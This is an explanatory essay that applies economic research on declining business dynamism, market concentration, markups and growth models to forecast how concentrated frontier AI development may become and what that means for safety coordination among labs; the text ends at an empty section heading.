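# Forecasting How Concentrated Frontier AI Will Become from the Evidence on Declining Business Dynamism

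## What business dynamism and market structure are, and why they bear on AI safety

Business dynamism is the pace at which new firms appear and existing firms grow, shrink and close. In the United States that pace has slowed since about 1980, and over the same decades large firms have taken a growing share of sales in many industries. Economists have proposed many causes and still disagree about them. Their research also bears on whether one company, a few or many will build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, a question that AI's history is still too short to settle.

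How concentrated frontier AI becomes affects who would have to agree to any limit on development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A lab may want to practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. A lab that does this alone loses ground to its competitors, so every lab has a reason to race, which means developing as fast as possible because its rivals do. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every frontier lab at once, would remove much of that reason.

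A single lab could slow down whenever its managers chose, without needing an agreement with anyone, but no competitor could check how it used its position. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, expect that if AI comes to match people at any cognitive task, market concentration would probably turn into political and social power as well. A few labs could negotiate and monitor one another, though a few evenly matched rivals might also race the hardest. With thirty labs, all thirty would have to accept a common rule, and a single refusal could undo it. These are first guesses, and there are serious arguments against each.

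### Measuring dynamism

The standard American figures come from the Business Dynamics Statistics, annual tables covering 1978 to 2023. The Census Bureau's *About this Program* defines an establishment as one physical place of business and a firm as everything under common control, so a restaurant chain with 300 branches is one firm and 300 establishments. The entry rate is the number of new firms in a year as a share of all firms. The bureau's *BDS Methodology* counts a firm as new only if all its establishments opened that year.

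Job reallocation is the number of jobs created plus the number destroyed in a year, as a share of employment. Suppose one company grows from 100 workers to 120 and another shrinks from 100 to 85. Employment rises by 5, but 20 jobs were created and 15 were destroyed, for a total of 35. The Census Bureau divides this total by average employment over the two years, here 202.5, which gives a rate of about 17 percent. High reallocation usually means workers are moving out of failing firms and into growing ones.

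These measures suit an economy of millions of firms but are poorly suited to frontier AI. With ten labs, a single newcomer in a year is the difference between an entry rate of zero and one of 10 percent. Counts of new firms also miss old companies that become new competitors. Meta, for example, had run social networks for years before it released a language model in 2023. For AI, then, "entry" has to mean entry into the market, whatever the age of the company.

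### Measuring concentration

Market structure covers how many firms serve a market, how large each is, and how easily others can enter. The part economists measure most often is concentration, the extent to which a few firms make most of the sales. They usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares.

In a hypothetical market, four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales. The HHI is the sum of the squared shares, 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives larger firms more weight, so the largest firm accounts for more than half of the index with 40 percent of sales. Dividing 10,000, the HHI of a monopoly, by this market's HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, about 3.3. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2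 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* illustrates the threshold with a market of five equal firms, which scores 2,000, and one of six, which scores 1,667. Any market with five or fewer firms is therefore highly concentrated by this standard, however evenly they share it. The threshold dates from the 1982 merger guidelines. The agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it to 1,800 in 2023. The Global Legal Post reports that they kept the 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration.

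An HHI is only as good as its market definition, which for frontier AI depends on which models count as "frontier". The index will be low if the market includes every company that sells a language model, but it may be several times higher if the market includes only companies whose models match the best available.

### Why concentration and market power differ

Market power is a firm's ability to influence the price it charges and, in practice, to hold that price above marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The markup is price divided by marginal cost, so a product with a price of $10 and a marginal cost of $4 has a markup of 2.5.

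A fixed cost does not change with the amount sold, and a sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Training an AI model is a fixed cost because it costs the same for a thousand users or a billion, and most of that cost is also sunk. A building full of chips is a fixed cost too, but it is only partly sunk because the owner can rent the chips to someone else. The marginal cost of running the model is mainly the computing needed to answer one more request.

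High fixed costs make markups hard to interpret. Suppose a lab has $10 billion in yearly sales and spends $4 billion on answering requests and $6 billion on research and training. If each request costs the same to answer, the lab's markup is 2.5, which would suggest substantial market power, yet it makes no profit. In general, according to *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (Syverson, 2019), the markup equals the ratio of average to marginal cost, divided by one minus the share of revenue that is pure profit. A large markup can therefore reflect large profits, large fixed costs or both.

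Concentration is even harder to interpret, because it is a result of competition rather than a cause. Syverson works through two textbook cases with opposite implications. In the first, a few firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to make. The average margin, as a share of price, then equals the HHI divided by the price sensitivity of demand, so more concentration goes with more market power. In the second, firms with different costs sell somewhat different products. When buyers become more willing to switch, high-cost firms lose their customers and close, lower-cost firms grow, and margins fall while concentration rises. Syverson concludes that we generally cannot tell from the HHI alone whether higher concentration reflects more or less market power.

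A simple model in Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, makes the second case easy to see with numbers. Identical firms enter a market until the margin each earns just covers its fixed costs, including a yearly charge for the sunk cost of getting in. Rearranged, the condition is:

number of firms = (share of price above marginal cost × total sales) ÷ yearly fixed cost per firm

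Suppose total sales are $100 billion, the markup is 2 and each lab has a fixed cost of $10 billion. Half of sales is margin, so the market has $50 billion to cover fixed costs and supports five labs, with an HHI of 2,000. If a price war cuts the markup to 1.25 and total sales stay the same, the margin falls to $20 billion, the market supports two labs, and the HHI rises to 5,000. Fiercer competition has more than doubled concentration. By the same formula, a growing market doesn't make room for more labs if each lab's spending grows as fast as total sales.

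Covarrubias and colleagues call concentration "good" when it comes from better leading firms, larger scale or customers switching more easily, and "bad" when it comes from barriers that keep rivals out. An industry can have both kinds. In late 2024, frontier AI had few leading labs and little sign of pricing power. Korinek and Vipra judged it close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until price barely covers marginal cost.

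The number of labs and the intensity of their rivalry are separate facts, and both matter for safety. The number determines how many parties a common rule has to bind, and each lab would lose more by slowing down when the rivalry is intense.

### The argument in five steps

The case for forecasting the structure of frontier AI from research on dynamism runs as follows:

1. Since about 1980, business dynamism in the United States has fallen and concentration has risen.
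2. A few identifiable causes explain most of that change.
3. Frontier AI has those causes to an unusual degree.
4. The market for frontier models will therefore be concentrated.
5. Concentration changes the prospects for agreement on safety.

Official statistics and company accounts provide evidence on step 1. *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (Akcigit and Ates, 2019) collects the main findings, including lower entry, slower job reallocation and higher markups. The current dispute is over where to draw market boundaries. As Syverson notes, a restaurant chain that opens branches in many towns raises national concentration even where it gives local diners one more choice.

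Step 2 requires growth models and comparisons between industries and countries. The candidate causes include economies of scale (average cost falls as output rises), intangible capital (lasting assets without physical form, such as software and data), slower knowledge diffusion (technology spreads more slowly from leading firms to those behind them), regulation, and an ageing population. When Akcigit and Ates tested four causes against one another in a model, slower diffusion accounted for more than 70 percent of most of the symptoms, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

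Which cause is right matters a great deal, because not all of them carry over to AI. Slow workforce growth may well explain why fewer Americans open shops and workshops, but it has no bearing on how many companies can afford a giant training run. Step 3 needs evidence on what training costs and how quickly followers catch up, and that evidence only partly supports the argument. Frontier AI plainly has large fixed costs, but slow diffusion, the cause that did best in Akcigit and Ates's test, is much less evident. By Korinek and Vipra's count, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 within about 20 months of its release. We should therefore expect a concentrated AI market if scale drove the national trend, but be much less sure of one if slow diffusion did.

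Step 4 can also draw on direct evidence from market shares, prices, and the entry and exit of labs. Strong enough direct evidence would make the first three steps unnecessary, but the available evidence covers only a few years of a fast-changing market, so longer histories are needed. Step 4 can fail even if the first three steps hold, because the entry formula assumes that firms leave when they cannot cover their costs. Investors may fund an unprofitable lab for years, and a government may want a national lab whatever it costs.

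Nothing in the first four steps bears on step 5, which depends on formal models of racing, experiments with competing groups, the record of what labs have agreed to so far, and antitrust law. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The Department of Justice treats a merger in a concentrated market as suspect partly because it may "increase coordination among the remaining competitors". Coordination on prices harms customers, but having few competitors might also help labs coordinate on safety. On the other hand, Akcigit and Ates model each industry as a contest between a leader and a follower, and competition is strongest when the two are level. Once the leader is far ahead, both have less reason to compete hard. Pacing could therefore be harder with two evenly matched labs than with five trailing a clear leader.

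### Which market: chips, cloud, models and applications

The five steps concern the market for frontier models, one layer of a longer supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced links among about 9,700 organisations. Chip designers and makers, such as NVIDIA and TSMC, are furthest upstream, meaning furthest from the final user. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services buy chips and rent out computing, and other firms supply data. The labs use these inputs to train models, which application builders downstream turn into products for offices, hospitals and households.

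Each layer has its own structure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put several of them on the HHI scale as of July 2026:

| Layer | Main suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML alone | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic chips | TSMC, with 90 percent | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | three firms | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | three firms with 63 percent | 1,410 |

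Akimitsu's HHI for frontier models is about 1,150, below the official threshold. It is weak evidence about sales because it is based on usage at OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers are probably the ones most inclined to shop around, and the data leave out customers who buy directly from a lab. Cen and colleagues also calculate an HHI for the model layer, using counts of documented business relationships, and they expect that revenue shares would show more concentration.

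The layers also overlap in ownership. The FTC, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment in total, and all three cloud companies also develop AI models. Google is thus a supplier, an investor and a competitor to Anthropic. When the same few companies finance the labs and rent them computers, a count of labs can overstate the number of independent parties to an agreement.

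Upstream concentration might also make a common rule easier to enforce. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that computing power is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it, and because so few firms produce it. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. A government with authority over that firm could in principle limit dozens of labs without their consent, as long as the labs had no other source of chips.

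## Statistics on firm entry and concentration since 1980

It is hard to dispute that American business became less dynamic between about 1980 and 2019. Concentration has clearly risen in most industries when economists measure it nationally, but it has fallen in some narrower markets. The number of new businesses has grown again since 2020.

Akcigit and Ates describe the long decline in business dynamism with ten facts, most of them from other economists' work. The firm entry rate fell, young firms' share of economic activity shrank, job reallocation slowed, and firms' growth rates became more alike. Concentration, markups and profits rose, while labour's share of output fell, most of all in the industries where concentration rose most. The productivity gap between leading firms and the rest also widened. Some of these facts are much better supported than others.

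### Entry, young firms and job reallocation

The US firm entry rate in the Business Dynamics Statistics fell from 13.7 percent in 1978 to 8.4 percent in 2020, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The number of new firms hardly changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* gives 486,647 for 1978 and 519,559 for 2022. The rate fell because the total number of firms grew by about half, from roughly 3.6 million in 1978 to roughly 5.4 million in 2020 (estimated from the rates and counts).

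The choice of years matters too, because entry drops sharply in recessions. NCSES's *Business Dynamics and Investment*, from the statistical arm of the National Science Foundation, lists 541,317 new firms in 2006 and 379,145 in 2010, a fall of 30 percent. By 2019 the number had risen to 453,027.

As new firms became a smaller share of all firms, young firms came to employ a smaller share of workers. In the chart that Akcigit and Ates reproduce, firms less than five years old had about a sixth of all employment in the early 1980s and about a tenth by the early 2010s. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics Trace Evolution of Job Growth, Employment at U.S. Firms* (2022), the number of young firms fell while the difference in growth rates between young and old firms stayed about the same. Large firms' share of employment rose from 41 percent in 1978 to 48 percent in 2019,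 though the change varied widely between industries.

Job reallocation fell by about a quarter, from about 32 percent of employment a year in 1997–1999 to 24 percent in 2017–2019 (Decker and Haltiwanger 2023, *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*). Some of this decline may be harmless, since workers lose fewer jobs in a calmer economy. But the paper cites evidence that firms had become less likely to grow when their productivity improved, which would leave more workers in less productive firms.

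The spread of firms' growth rates also narrowed, so fewer firms grew much faster than average. Akcigit and Ates note that job reallocation fell for decades in retail and services, but that the pronounced fall in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, began only in the early 2000s. Young high-tech firms also lost ground after 2000. The sector closest to AI did not simply follow the national trend, which is a reason for caution when using that trend to forecast AI.

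### Concentration in national industries

The best-known evidence on concentration comes from Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. They used the Economic Census, which surveys nearly all American businesses every five years, to calculate the four largest firms' share of sales in each of several hundred industries. Between 1982 and 2012, the average share rose from 38 to 43 percent in manufacturing and from 15 to 30 percent in retail.

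Autor and colleagues call highly productive firms that take a growing share of their industry's sales "superstar" firms. This is "good" concentration in Covarrubias and colleagues' sense, because it can happen without any firm keeping competitors out.

Corporate concentration was rising long before 1980. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, collected a century of tax statistics that sort American corporations by size. The largest 1 percent owned about 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in 2018. Over the same period, the share of the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and faster in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

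Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most in industries and periods with heavy investment in research and information technology. Industries with larger increases in concentration also grew faster, which would be unexpected if the leading firms had mainly been restricting output to raise prices. They take this as a sign of growing economies of scale. Frontier labs spend an unusually large share of their money on research and computing, so if this historical pattern holds, their market should be concentrated.

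The rising share of assets held by the largest 1 percent of American corporations doesn't show how concentrated frontier AI will become, because that group includes thousands of companies across every industry. Its share could reach 97 percent whether each market had a dozen companies or only one.

### Local markets and product markets

National figures can also mislead when customers shop close to home. If ten towns of equal size each have a single grocer, the HHI in every town is 10,000, but the national HHI is 1,000, because each grocer has 10 percent of national sales. If a chain then opens a shop in every town and wins half the customers in each, the chain has 50 percent of national sales and each grocer has 5 percent. The national HHI rises to 2,750, but the HHI in every town falls to 5,000.

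Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found that national concentration rose while local concentration fell across much of the American economy between 1990 and 2014. The local decline was steeper when they measured concentration over smaller areas. When one of an industry's largest firms opened a branch in a new area, concentration there usually dropped and stayed lower for years.

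The evidence of falling local concentration comes from a commercial database of business locations that fills many gaps with estimates. Smith and Ocampo (2025), in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration*, used Census records of what each shop sold and found that local retail concentration had also risen, though by less than national concentration. The Census records are the better source, so the evidence of a local decline is doubtful in retail, the sector where local markets matter most.

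This dispute matters little for frontier models, because a customer in any American town can buy from the same labs over the internet. The national trend is therefore the relevant comparison. The definition of the product is a more serious problem.

Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, used survey data on the brands that Americans bought from 1994 to 2019. They grouped products by what buyers regard as substitutes, as an antitrust agency would, and assigned each brand to its owner. About 42 percent of these markets were highly concentrated, even by the threshold then in force, a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500, which was looser than today's. Concentration within these markets had been falling since 1994, but it had been rising when the same markets were combined into broad sectors.

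The two results are consistent if large, efficient companies have been entering one another's markets. Each market then gains a competitor while the same few companies take a larger share of the whole sector. Similarly, when a big technology company starts selling language models, buyers get one more supplier and the technology sector becomes more concentrated. National industry statistics would record only the increase in concentration.

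### Markups, profits and labour's share

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average markup of listed American companies rose from about 1.2 in 1980 to about 1.6 in 2016. The median markup barely moved. The average rose because companies with high markups raised them further and gained market share.

Company accounts don't report marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred the markup from a formula:

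markup = output elasticity × (sales ÷ spending on variable inputs)

Variable inputs are those a firm can adjust quickly, such as materials and production workers. Their output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1 percent more of them. Suppose the elasticity is 0.85 and a firm spends $70 on variable inputs for every $100 of sales. Its markup is 0.85 × 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.2. If that spending falls to $53 and the elasticity stays the same, the markup rises to about 1.6.

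The dispute is about what to count as a variable input. De Loecker and colleagues used an accounting item called cost of goods sold, which leaves out selling, general and administrative expenses such as marketing, management and much research. Akcigit and Ates point to objections by Traina and by Karabarbounis and Neiman, who argue that at least part of this overhead varies with output and belongs in the formula. Suppose the company above cut production spending from $70 to $53 but raised overhead from $15 to $32. Its total spending would still be $85 per $100 of sales. The formula would suggest a large gain in market power if it used only cost of goods sold, but no gain if it used total cost.

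When Traina included overhead, most of the rise in markups disappeared. De Loecker and colleagues replied that overhead is largely a fixed cost, which does not belong in a measure of marginal cost, and that they still found rising markups when they treated it as an additional input. Neither side can settle this from company accounts, which don't separate overhead that grows with output from overhead that doesn't. The safer conclusion is that large companies now spend relatively less on production and more on everything else, but how much of the extra margin is profit remains uncertain.

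Akcigit and Ates find that the profits of American nonfinancial companies rose as a share of GDP, so higher overhead probably did not absorb all of the gain. Labour's share of output has fallen since the early 1980s, within a range of about 60 to 68 percent. Autor and colleagues found that it fell more in industries where concentration rose more, in each of the six broad sectors they studied. They attribute this to superstar firms, which spend a smaller part of their revenue on wages. When these firms gain market share, the industry's average labour share falls even if no firm changes the share it spends on wages.

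Of the ten facts, the widening productivity gap has the weakest American evidence. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found the gap by comparing the most productive 5 percent of firms with all others across many rich countries in the 2000s and early 2010s. Their database covers few American firms, and other researchers found no such gap in the Netherlands. Akcigit and Ates nevertheless cite the gap as one of two reasons for focusing on slow knowledge diffusion, the explanation that did best in their model.

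### The rise in new businesses since 2020

Applications to start a business fell in March and April 2020, as the pandemic began, then reached a record in July. They surged again in 2021 and stayed high. Decker and Haltiwanger found that applications from businesses likely to hire workers were still more than 30 percent above their 2019 level in September 2023. Growth was strongest in industries that suited pandemic life, including online retail and technology, and was stronger in suburbs than in city centres.

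New employers followed with a delay. The entry rate reached 8.9 percent in 2021, the highest since the Great Recession according to Newman and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group. NCSES counts 521,312 new firms in 2022 and 508,777 in 2023. With about 5.5 million firms in total, the 2023 entry rate was slightly above 9 percent. That reverses only a small part of the fall since 1978, and the number of new firms was still below its 2006 level.

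Decker (2025), in *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?*, reports that new firms added 1.9 million jobs a year from 2022 to 2024, the most since 2007. In the most technology-heavy sectors, however, much of the expansion came from existing firms, which increased their openings of new establishments by more than new firms did.

Decker and Haltiwanger judged in 2023 that the long shift of activity towards large, old firms had paused and slightly reversed, but that it was too early to call the trend over. Business applications have since climbed further. *Application Accepted*, a Richmond Fed note (O'Trakoun 2026), reports that the four-week average of weekly applications rose from near 80,000 in early 2025 to near 130,000 in late December, then fell to about 110,000 by the end of February 2026.

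Monthly US business applications have been high but uneven in 2026. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) reports 534,947 applications in September. *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites the bureau's November release for the October figure of 501,609, a fall of 6 percent.

Some commentators already see a lasting recovery. *New Business Formation is Surging–Again*, a June 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites a company that tracks incorporations and counted 2.9 million new businesses in the first five months of the year. The post suggests that one person with online payment tools, automated bookkeeping and AI can now do work that used to need a small staff. That may be true, but such businesses would hardly affect statistics that count only firms with employees.

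### Why an application is not yet an employer

A business application is a request for an Employer Identification Number, which a business uses for federal taxes. Despite the name, many applicants never employ anyone. Some trade alone for years and others drop their plans, while those who do hire may take up to two years. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) makes it possible to compare the number of applications with the number likely to lead to a payroll:

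| June 2026, seasonally adjusted | Number | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| All business applications | 531,423 | 100% |
| Applications with features that make hiring likely | 149,714 | 28% |
| Applications that give a date for first wages | 35,695 | 6.7% |
| Projected employers within four quarters | 29,741 | 5.6% |
| Projected employers within eight quarters | 41,042 | 7.7% |

About one application in eighteen should therefore produce an employer within a year. This ratio changes over time. Nordqvist reports that in October 2026 applications fell by 6 percent but projected employers by only 1.8 percent. Applications have been especially misleading in retail, where Decker found that the number of actual new firms fell well short of what applications predicted, probably because many applicants were testing an idea or selling online alone. Since January 2026 the bureau has excluded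 applications linked to internet sales from its series of likely employers, according to the main page of its *Business Formation Statistics*.

Even the projected number of employers is uncertain. When the bureau published the June figures, it had a full year of hiring data only for those who applied up to December 2022. It estimates hiring by later applicants with a statistical model based on earlier ones. If founders with similar paperwork now hire less often, perhaps because software is doing more of the work, the model will predict too many employers.

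O'Trakoun expects the recent rise in business applications to lead to new businesses, because the two have historically moved together. Decker had already observed in mid-2025 that applications and employer entry seemed to be diverging, and a comparison with the 2010s fits that observation better. Applications in early 2026 were about twice their 2010s average, according to the industry figures in O'Trakoun's note. New employer firms in 2023, the last year with a full count, were only about 21 percent above their 2010s average.

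### Entry in industries exposed to AI

The newest applications have also come disproportionately from industries where AI could do more of the work. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher 2026) compares growth in applications across 19 broad sectors from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to March 2026. It scores each sector on an existing index that estimates how much AI's abilities overlap with the tasks workers perform there. For each additional point on the index, a sector's applications grew by an average of 15 percentage points more.

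For example, applications grew by 46 percent in professional services, which scores 1.71, and by 7 percent in construction, which scores −1.10. The fit is loose, because applications in finance, which has the highest score, also grew by only 7 percent. The association appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, then returned in spring 2024 and strengthened.

The relationship between exposure and applications weakens when Gallacher divides the economy into 83 narrower industries, and is clear only when larger industries are given more weight. Exposed industries were also often those that moved most easily to remote work, and in the narrower data their applications were already growing faster during the pandemic. Gallacher therefore does not rule out other causes.

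In all sectors combined, business applications with a planned date for first wages have declined since 2024, while total applications have surged. Gallacher thinks this may reflect a boom in one-person businesses. Most of these businesses, such as consultancies, could use AI without training a frontier model. Cheap access to AI could therefore increase the number of small firms in many industries while the number of frontier labs stays the same or shrinks.

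### Patterns and causes

The records show that firm entry and job reallocation fell from around 1980 to 2019 and that national concentration rose. We can't tell why from these records alone, because too many other things changed over the same decades. The workforce grew more slowly, firms spent more on software, and more occupations came to require a licence. Each of these trends correlates with falling entry, as would almost anything else that changed steadily in one direction over those forty years.

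Concentration had been rising for about half a century before 1980, so a cause that first appeared around 1980 cannot explain the whole rise. Entry has partly recovered since 2020 even though the population has kept ageing, so ageing cannot be the only influence on entry. But the recovery is as hard to explain as the decline, because the pandemic brought government payments, easy credit and remote work at the same time.

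## Growth models that explain the decline

Economists use simulated economies to study changes they can't test on the real one, such as a different tax rate over the past forty years. In several of these models, a single change lowers firm entry and raises concentration and markups. Economists disagree about what that change was, and their answers lead to different forecasts for frontier AI.

### How a calibrated model works as evidence

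These growth models use equations to describe how firms set prices, how much research they do and when new firms enter. The equations contain unknown numbers, called parameters, such as the cost of research. To calibrate a model, economists choose parameter values that make the simulated economy resemble the real one in a starting year, often around 1980. They then change one parameter, run the simulation forward and compare the result with what happened in the real economy.

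In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2023) judged each candidate cause by how well it reproduced ten trends together. Matching a single trend proves little, because many causes could produce it. Higher start-up costs would lower entry, for example, but if they left markups unchanged, they could not be the whole explanation.

### A race between two firms

In their model, every industry has two firms that make an identical product. The more productive firm, the leader, sets its price equal to the follower's marginal cost and takes all the sales. Each improvement multiplies a firm's productivity by a step size, s, and the gap, m, is the number of steps between the two firms. The leader's marginal cost is therefore the follower's cost divided by s^m. Because the price equals the follower's cost, the markup is s^m, and the leader's profit before research spending is:

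profit as a share of sales = 1 − s^(−m)

With a step size of 1.05, the leader keeps about 5 percent of sales as profit when it is one step ahead and 39 percent when it is ten steps ahead. Neither firm makes a profit when they are level.

Four events can change the gap:

- The leader's research succeeds and widens the gap by one step.
- The follower's research succeeds and narrows the gap by one step, or occasionally closes it completely.
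- A new firm's research succeeds, and the new firm replaces the follower at least one step closer to the leader.
- Knowledge diffuses, which means that the follower copies the leader's technology and draws level without any research success of its own.

Slower diffusion widens the gaps even if no firm changes its behaviour. Suppose leaders gain one step every two years, followers catch up by copying them once every ten years on average, and followers make no advances of their own. The average gap is then steps gained per year divided by catch-ups per year, or 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 steps. If copying slows to once every twenty years, the average gap doubles to 10 steps and average profit rises from 19 to 32 percent of sales.

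The wider gaps then discourage both research and entry. A follower earns nothing until it overtakes the leader. Because it moves one step at a time, it needs two successes if it is one step behind and eleven if it is ten steps behind, so a distant follower spends less on research. The leader also has less reason to do research as its lead grows. Its first step ahead raises profit by almost 5 percent of sales, but going from a gap of 10 to a gap of 11 adds only about 3 percent. Entry falls because most new firms start as followers, and a follower's prospects are now worse.

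Rare copying also has an opposite effect, because a lead then lasts longer and is worth more, which gives firms more reason to try for one. In their earlier work on the simple version of the model, Akcigit and Ates distinguish this incentive effect from the composition effect, the shift of industries towards wide gaps. Theory alone can't determine which effect is larger, so they needed a calibration.

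### Which cause fits best

The working-paper version, *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2019), gives the full calibration. It compares four causes: lower corporate taxes, higher research subsidies, higher entry costs and slower diffusion. Tax and subsidy rates are on record, but Akcigit and Ates had to infer entry costs and the speed of diffusion from how firms behaved.

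They began by changing one cause at a time, and made the policy changes much larger than the real ones. Cutting the corporate tax rate from 30 percent to zero had almost no effect on entry. Raising research subsidies from 5 to 50 percent lowered entry only slightly and reduced the profit share, because leading firms hired more researchers and drove up wages. They then quadrupled the entry cost, an increase chosen to match the fall in entry, but markups hardly changed. Followers were less likely to be replaced by a newcomer, so they did more research and stayed closer to the leaders.

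The 65 percent cut in diffusion, like the changes to the other causes, was chosen to match the fall in entry. But it also moved markups, profits, labour's share, job reallocation and the other trends in the right direction, which none of the other causes did.

Akcigit and Ates then let all four causes change together between 1980 and 2010, with taxes and subsidies following their actual paths. The best fit had entry costs rising by 60 percent and diffusion falling by 60 percent. To measure each cause's contribution, they held that cause at its 1980 value, ran the simulation again and calculated how much of the change disappeared:

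| Trend in the model | Lower taxes | Higher subsidies | Higher entry costs | Slower diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower entry rate | −8% | 0% | 18% | 51% |
| Slower job reallocation | −7% | 0% | 14% | 49% |
| Smaller employment share of young firms | −13% | −8% | −1% | 71% |
| Lower labour share | −9% | −8% | 4% | 79% |
| Higher markups | 8% | 11% | 4% | 84% |
| Higher concentration | 4% | 7% | −7% | 96% |

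A negative number means the cause pushed against the observed trend. The rows don't add up to 100 percent because the causes interact. For example, the entry row adds up to only about 60 percent.

These percentages are shares of the change in the model, which can be much smaller than the change in the real economy. The clearest case is concentration, which rose by about 1 percentage point in the model and by about 5 in the manufacturing data that Akcigit and Ates used for comparison. Slower diffusion explains nearly all of the model's rise, but that rise is only about a fifth of the actual one. The model understates the rise because it allows only two values for concentration in an industry, an HHI of 5,000 when the firms are evenly matched and 10,000 when they are not.

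The result for entry also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Akcigit and Ates repeated the exercise with followers ten times as likely to close the whole gap through their own research. Slower diffusion then accounted for 1 percent of the fall in entry instead of 51 percent. It accounted for none of the fall when they used another common assumption about how quickly research costs rise. Higher entry costs explained most of the decline in both cases. Slower diffusion still explained at least half of the rise in markups. The evidence that it kept new firms out, which is the main question for AI forecasts, is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it raised markups.

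Three other popular explanations fitted worse. Lower interest rates raised entry in the model, because they made future profits more valuable. Making ideas harder to find reduced entry but also lowered markups and concentration. Weaker bargaining power for workers raised both markups and entry.

The calibrated speed of diffusion is very low. It falls from 2.78 percent a year, at which a leader would expect a follower to copy it about once in 36 years, to 1.09 percent, or about once in 92 years. Followers can also catch up through their own research, so they would close the gap sooner than these figures imply. Akcigit and Ates chose both rates to make the model fit, rather than observing them directly.

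Patent records offer some independent support. Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023), in *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, report that the firms with the most patents have been producing and buying a growing share of patents, and that a larger share of patents ends up in court. Market concentration, markups and profits are also higher where patents are more concentrated. We would expect these patterns if leading firms were using patents to block imitation, but also if the best firms simply invented more.

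To apply this model to frontier AI, we would need to know how far the leading lab advances in the time a follower takes to match it. Fast copying does not by itself keep followers close to the leader. In the simplified example above, followers that catch up every twenty years are ten steps behind on average. Followers that catch up every year would be just as far behind if the leader gained ten steps a year. Other labs caught up with GPT-4 extremely fast by the model's standards, but the leading labs were improving their models in the meantime.

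### Software and other intangible inputs

*Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (De Ridder, 2024) starts from a change in how firms produce. A company that develops its own software pays for it once and can then use it for any number of sales, so its fixed cost rises and its marginal cost falls. De Ridder estimates that fixed costs grew from 13 to 23 percent of total costs at listed American companies between 1979 and 2015, and from 9 to 14 percent in France between 1994 and 2016.

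In this model, entry falls when some firms get larger savings than others from the same spending on software, because those firms can then charge less. High fixed costs alone do not discourage entry. If every firm used software equally well, higher margins would give all of them more reason to do research, and growth could rise.

Suppose an established firm breaks even at $80 and a challenger at $100. The challenger's product has to be more than 25 percent better, or the established firm can win the customers back by cutting its price. If the product is only 20 percent better, it never reaches the market, the challenger's research is wasted, and later inventors cannot build on it.

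At first, the firms that use software best take over one product after another and lower costs as they go, so productivity grows unusually fast. Later, these firms are already in most of the markets that potential entrants and less efficient firms might try, so those potential entrants and less efficient firms do less research. Total research spending still rises, but it is concentrated in fewer firms, where each extra dollar achieves less. In De Ridder's American calibration, growth is above its old rate for eight years and eventually settles 0.3 percentage points below it. The entry rate falls by 4.6 percentage points, close to the actual fall of 5.3 points between 1978 and 2020, and the average markup rises by 14.6 points. In the French calibration the effects are much smaller, with growth 0.1 points lower and the entry rate 1.1 points lower.

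De Ridder agrees with Akcigit and Ates that followers have trouble catching up but gives a different reason. In his model, a challenger can match or exceed the leader's product and still lose on price, even in a market where technical knowledge spreads quickly. In AI, several labs might know how to train an equally good model while only some could sell access to it cheaply.

The quantity to measure is therefore the gap between an established lab's break-even price and a new lab's for a model of the same quality. The fixed-cost share of a lab's spending is easier to find, but it would not show whether established labs have an advantage if every lab had a similar share. The size of quality improvements also matters, because a new lab with a 25 percent cost disadvantage will struggle to compete if models improve by 10 percent at a time, but not if each generation is twice as useful as the last.

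### Efficient firms that spread across markets

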